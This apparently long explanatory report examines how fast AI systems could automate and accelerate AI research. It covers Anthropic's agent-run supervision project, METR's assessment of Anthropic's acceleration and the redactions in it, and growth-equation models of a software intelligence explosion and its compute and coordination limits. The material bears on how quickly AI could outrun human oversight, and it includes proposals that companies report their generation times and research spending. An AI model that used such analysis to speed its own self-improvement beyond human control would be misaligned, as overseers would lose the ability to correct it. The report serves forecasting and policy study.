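How well the model compares with researchers depends on how often the researchers go wrong. If a share q of their decisions are detours, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of cases. That reaches one half only when q is about 0.68, so the model would match researchers only if roughly two thirds of their decisions were detours. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so some of the preferred ones might have failed in practice. The test supports using Claude for a second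 opinion when a project is stuck, but it gives much less reason to let Claude direct a project.

### A whole research project

In April 2026, Anthropic published an AI safety project in which Claude agents did nearly all the work. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of a problem people may face with AI systems that know more than they do. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again.

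The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak model does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could reach. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean getting the strong model to 64.6% with only the weak model's help, and recovering 97% would mean getting it to 79.4%.

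The agents therefore had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, who might have done better with more time. A company may not care about this, because it can buy agent hours far more easily than it can hire researchers. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result scored well in the test setting but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it would need to work. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which made the rest easier to automate.

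Beating what two people managed in a week is easier than finding an idea that the whole field has missed. Anthropic has responded to this kind of doubt by saying that breakthroughs, such as the basic network design that all the leading models now use, come years apart. In between, it says, developers mostly make something bigger, find out what goes wrong and fix it, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This argument is weaker if a few rare ideas account for much of the progress.

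### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could do much of this work without making new models arrive any faster. METR examined the overall pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR had more access than outside evaluators usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those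 models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

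The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for which models were included or how the index was built. Capability has no natural unit, so METR had to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

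Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A doubling at one company could therefore partly reflect that company catching up.

Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Including the internal models makes a lasting change in the rate more likely. An outsider who watches only product launches can therefore fall far behind.

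METR's overall judgment of "about twice as fast" reflects the index as well as evidence it could not publish. Not everyone on its team agreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but Anthropic's own staff had no agreed answer.

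One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, the researcher said, they now try far more ideas. This suggests that AI can speed up research even if people still supply the ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help researchers would need from AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation uses "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Suppose each had been growing by one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still grows by one, efficiency must grow by three, which is three times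 as fast as before.

Better methods in turn take both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that the rate of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour times experiment compute:

rate ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for a range of about 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's emoji polls.

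The agreement may be a coincidence, since the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the total in the same example rises from 2 to 2.8. Efficiency must then grow 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much labour. The calculation also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, a given acceleration would require even more labour.

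### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR said that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold development back. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

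Readers can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can compare the 1.9 with the 1.4 and the range from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't examine most of the reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

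There is still some reason to trust the assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and published several reasons why it might be wrong, including that Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many benchmarks. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saying that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

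### Where human judgment is still needed

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so scores could rise faster with almost no change in open-ended research. Two weeks later, METR looked at this more directly in a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving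 exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

Two of the new tasks show the difference. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, who has doubts about fast automation, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure their performance.

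Programming is the most automated part of AI research, followed by experiments with a fixed goal and results that can be scored quickly. AI does much of the work of finding faults and reproducing results, and it often helps choose the next step in a project. It is still mostly people who choose the problems, decide whether to believe a result, and recognise when an approach has reached a dead end. In October, METR believed that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central stages of training without human help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could soon change.

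Designing evaluations may be the most important of the missing skills. A closed loop has to test each new model as well as build it, and old tests stop being useful as models improve. AI systems that cannot write useful new tests would have to measure their progress with tests that people made for earlier models, or wait for people to write better ones.

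## How fast the loop could run

If AI systems acquired the judgment they still lack and could do every part of AI research, progress would jump at once, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human researchers. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI research labour grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have an equation for this balance, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find.

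### The automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, assuming that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's models. If these systems needed 100 times as much compute for the same day's work, the same chips would support 200,000 AI researchers, still far more than the thousands of people who do research at frontier companies.

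Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the ability. At the slower rate, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after about two years, and at the faster rate after about eight months. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same increase.

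### The growth equation

To work out whether a growing workforce would produce accelerating progress, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their speed and skill. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the labour doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. For simplicity, the equation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

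Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the improvement as a proportion of what already exists:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

Every doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β unless research labour rises to compensate. Agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all followed this pattern and needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. As long as people do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies hire and train them.

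Full automation makes E depend on A. Suppose that every software improvement makes models cheaper to run. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the growth rate gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls, because each improvement contributes too little labour to find the next one as quickly.

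Over time, doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, where r is this ratio. With r = 2, doubling the input eventually makes the software four times as efficient, which under full automation means four times as many AI researchers. With r = 0.5, it makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and the loop fizzles out.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r under full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from the period when people did the work. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of computing in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In image recognition, for example, OpenAI had found that the compute needed to run the best algorithms fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.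 Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown.

That puts r above 1, which led them to think that AI systems able to automate all AI research might produce dramatically better successors within months, even without more chips. They expected limited compute for experiments and long training runs to slow this down, but not necessarily to prevent it.

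Ho and Whitfill (2025) give uncertainty ranges for such estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, which just excludes values below 1, where the loop would fizzle out. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, do not exclude them.

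The data have some weaknesses that these intervals don't cover. Counting papers on language models misses work in neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired part of the design of today's language models. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

They therefore tried a second method, which uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Expressed as continuous annual growth rates, compute grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Compute made up about two thirds of the spending on research, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

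r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

On this measure, r is almost exactly at the threshold. But OpenAI also draws on research from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

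For the first doubling, they use an estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 3.4 months and the one after it 2.6. To become ten times as fast, progress needs log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The software would be several hundred times as good as at the start, by whatever measure A stands for.

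The result depends heavily on r. The table shows the result for other values of r, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 97% | about 10 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | about 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | about 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | about 9 months |

Society would have a decade to adapt if r were 1.05, but less than a year and a half if r were 1.39. Both values are well within the uncertainty for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

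The example starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that would come when millions of AI researchers started work. The equation works badly for that jump. With λ = 1.40, a workforce 1,000 times as large would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which implies that infinitely many brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing software limits how much extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

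### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The estimated value of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. At that value, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. One possible explanation is that compute grew along with the number of papers, and some of the effect of compute was attributed to researchers.

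If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. Keeping β fixed probably overcorrects, because the data constrain r better than they constrain λ or β separately. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 1, β falls to 0.72, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

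The growth of compute is a more serious problem, because some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, describes a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The algorithm was the same in both runs, so part of what looks like research progress came from building bigger models. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not get this part, so its r would be lower than the historical one.

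There may be a way around this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. AI systems limited to fixed compute might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Academic researchers, who have few chips, already do this to some extent.

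Fixed compute also limits experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments matter as much as OpenAI's spending suggests, and the compute for them stops growing, r falls to a third of its estimated value. All their central estimates would then be below 1.

Other corrections would raise r. Several earlier estimates assumed that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The best guess in the Epoch AI article is a tenth, with an 80% interval from a half to a fiftieth. If research effort grew as previously estimated, replacing threefold annual progress with tenfold would multiply r by ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1. But the article attributes much of this progress to better training data and growing compute, and AI systems doing the research might not be able to sustain either on their own.

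The remaining difficulty is what A measures. Making a model more efficient to run clearly lets a company run more copies. Making training more efficient instead lets it train a better model with the same chips, and existing estimates of r use this second kind of efficiency. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. It could also be too generous, because intelligence has plausibly improved much more slowly than efficiency. Ord notes that mathematical models of this type describe a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous, and that there is still no proper model of rising intelligence.

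### Generation time

If each doubling in the worked example kept taking 0.76 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months. Taken literally, this means the software would then be infinitely good. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. People who use such equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail, as an equation for unlimited population growth fails when food runs short.

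The infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. An actual loop runs in steps, because developers, human or automated, have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only under two conditions:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
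- the gains in capability from each trip add up to an infinite total

Failing either condition rules out the infinity, even if the loop easily meets the other. The table compares two loops. The first has a fixed generation time and enormous gains, with capability starting at 2 and squaring on every trip. The second has a generation time that halves on every trip but small gains, with capability starting at 1 and rising by 1 each time.

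| Trip | Fixed: months elapsed | Fixed: capability | Halving: months elapsed | Halving: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | about 4.3 billion | 11.625 | 6 |

The fixed loop eventually grows faster than any exponential, but its capability is finite at any date because it has completed a finite number of trips, each adding a finite amount. The halving loop has gained little after five trips. But its trips take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total, so it would complete infinitely many within a year, and its capability would grow without limit. The speed explosion that Chalmers described works this way, with faster computers halving the time to the next doubling of speed.

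Generation time also has to shrink quickly enough for capability to become infinite by a finite date. If successive generations took 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit, so capability would stay finite at every date. The same is true if generation time cannot fall below some minimum, even a single day.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short the loop can get. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines. Improving pre-training takes months. An AI agent might take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but this changes only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains would soon run out.

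If generation time has such a floor and each trip around the loop multiplies capability by a constant factor, an explosion would begin with capability growing exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, generation time would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once generation time reached its floor, capability would grow exponentially at a much faster rate, then level off when the improvements ran out. That could happen well short of any theoretical maximum, for example because the systems had reached the best that neural networks on silicon chips can do, or because they lacked the data to learn some skills.

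A floor on generation time would not rule out the tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example, where the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If a generation still took three months, each new system would have to be about 64 times as good as the last (six doublings) to keep up that pace. That would be demanding, but mathematically possible. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the theorem, because even a constant tenfold speed-up in research would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

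Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ passes β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can otherwise differ a great deal. In the worked example, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and the exponent 1.3.

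The theorem implies that anyone watching for an explosion can't tell from a few months of rising growth rates where the process is heading. Suppose a company's models improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This would be faster than exponential growth, but capability would never become infinite even if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

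The choice of measure can also mislead. An AI system's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task it can complete, could in theory rise to infinity if the system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still learn new skills less efficiently than a person.

### How close today's loop is to sustaining itself

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes its own progress speed up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

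The loop has three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has a strength, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains an acceleration if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

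Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds around 6.5 points, so the second strength is 6.5. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point of capability must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

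To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview for the end. Spread over 16 points, this comes to ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per point. AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12, instead of 4, to reach the threshold.

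The staff's estimate is probably too high, and total research effort rises by less than people's productivity, because research also needs experiments. On these figures, the loop was not sustaining itself. By October, Anthropic staff polled informally were reporting a 12-fold speed-up, but their newer models should also have scored more points, which raises the total gain required for the loop to sustain itself.

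The second and third strengths multiply to about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency currently adds roughly 0.6% to research effort. Chan and colleagues assume it would add 1% under full automation. The two strengths would then multiply to 1, and the test would reduce to the condition r > 1, because r is the return to research. Automation therefore strengthens the loop even if new ideas get no easier to find.

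The conclusion that the loop is too weak is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. Other changes would strengthen the conclusion. If AI had only doubled the staff's productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

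The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free. Training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the step that AI cannot improve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most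 twice as fast.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might quickly get better at optimising algorithms, and so at improving their own, but improve more slowly at work whose results are harder to check. Mathematics and programming could then advance very quickly while much of the economy changed slowly.

An experiment by METR gives some direct evidence of how much research extra inference compute can produce. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find very little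 more. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better models may make more progress. But if the pattern is general, a company that ran 20 million copies of such an agent would get much less from them than from 20 million people.

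## Physical limits on self-improvement

A data centre full of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Training runs would still take months, some experiments would have to wait for the results of others, and new chips would come from factories that take years to build. The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use leaves all of this out. How much this omission matters depends largely on whether better researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

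### Researchers and experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with this function:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (people and AI systems together), and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. F is the resulting research effort, which replaces E in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of one eventually makes adding more of the other useless. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

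Take σ = 0.5, equal weights, and experiment compute fixed at 1. The function then simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 2L / (1 + L)

One unit of labour gives a research effort of 1, 100 units give 1.98, and even infinite labour gives only 2. Near this ceiling, progress would slow again, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find and research effort could not rise to compensate. With σ = 2, the function becomes F = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², which has no ceiling.

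| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 16 times the starting level at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large jump.

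A company could also move chips from one use to another. Suppose it gives half its chips to AI researchers and half to their experiments, and better software then lets each chip run 100 times as many researchers. With σ = 0.5, research effort only doubles if the split stays the same. If the company cuts the researchers' share to 9% and uses the other chips for experiments, effort rises 3.3-fold. Being able to move chips also raises the ceiling on effort from two to four times the starting level. Few models of the loop include such choices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, and leaves the division of compute to future work.

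Whitfill and Wu conclude that when σ is above 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires r to exceed 1. When σ is below 1, it requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down buys more compute per researcher. A tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages should lead the company to buy about 3.2 times as much compute per researcher if σ is 0.5, and 100 times as much if σ is 2. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

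The baseline model measures experiments by the compute they use and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that plentiful labour could make up for scarce compute. The alternative model counts near-frontier experiments, which are the informative tests a company can run given the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would not speed up progress unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

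The two models give opposite results because training runs grew so quickly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of a test at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these tests, which suggests that their researchers could not do without them.

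The baseline model uses better data. But if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. The baseline estimate is also less robust. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, while the alternative estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

The alternative model also has a serious weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiment compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate "could be badly wrong". Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development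 compute in 2024, which is a reason to doubt the assumed ratio.

Both estimates also come from a decade in which compute per researcher rose. Under full automation, the number of researchers would suddenly grow by a factor of thousands while the number of chips stayed the same. Past spending is therefore weak evidence about what would happen, whichever model is right.

### Getting more from small experiments

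Suppose a company has a third as much compute for experiments as for its largest training run. That is too little for one full-sized test. If the company can learn the same thing from runs a thousandth of the size, it has enough for about 333. Developers already do this to some extent, by fitting curves to the results of very small runs to predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions.

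Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind would not remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the number of useful experiments rose along with the number of researchers. Small runs can also mislead. A researcher who looked only at them would have badly underestimated the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

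Software progress reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the full training run by the same proportion. If the company uses the freed compute to train a more capable model, it can run no more near-frontier tests than before. To run more, it would have to save compute mainly on experiments, for example by stopping unpromising runs early or choosing more carefully what to test. More and better research labour could help with both.

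Some improvements need no training experiment. If a program rewrites code to give the same answers faster, a computer can check the answers and time the code immediately. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a large language model's training time by 1%. A team of AI researchers could find many such improvements without using the experiment budget, although a program that already uses its chips well can be sped up only a little.

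These replies make a hard ceiling less likely but do not rule one out. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. Those reports would give a much better estimate than 27 observations with a guessed ratio.

### Work that has to wait

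More chips would not remove every delay. If a company trained its models one after another, and each needed a new three-month training run, it would get four models a year however fast its researchers worked. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

If training became ten times as efficient, a company could reproduce the result of a three-month run in about nine days. But training a better model would take longer, so the company would have to choose between frequent small improvements and rare large ones.

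A company could also keep improving a model it had already trained. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, builds on an existing model and can take much less time than a new pre-training run. Better tools and instructions can make a model more useful without changing its weights. Each cycle of self-improvement could be much shorter with these methods, but it is unclear how far a company could go before it needed a new base model.

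Some research steps also have to be done one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. However many of today's engineers joined the factory, they would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. The same applies to AI experiments, because many of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish a single experiment sooner.

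Coordination sets another limit. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their complete records. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that this could slow copies of Claude even if each were as clever as Einstein, since a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than members of human teams do.

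Trammell treats the ability to divide and recombine research as a technology that improves like any other, and says effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. A value of r above 1 would then be necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

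Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. METR did not try to separate the two in its NanoGPT experiment.

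### Software, chip design and chip production

If a fixed stock of chips limits the software loop, AI systems could still help make more and better chips. Forethought distinguishes three loops. In March 2025, it estimated how likely each was to accelerate by itself after full automation, and by what factor each could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room for improvement |
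|---|---|---|---|
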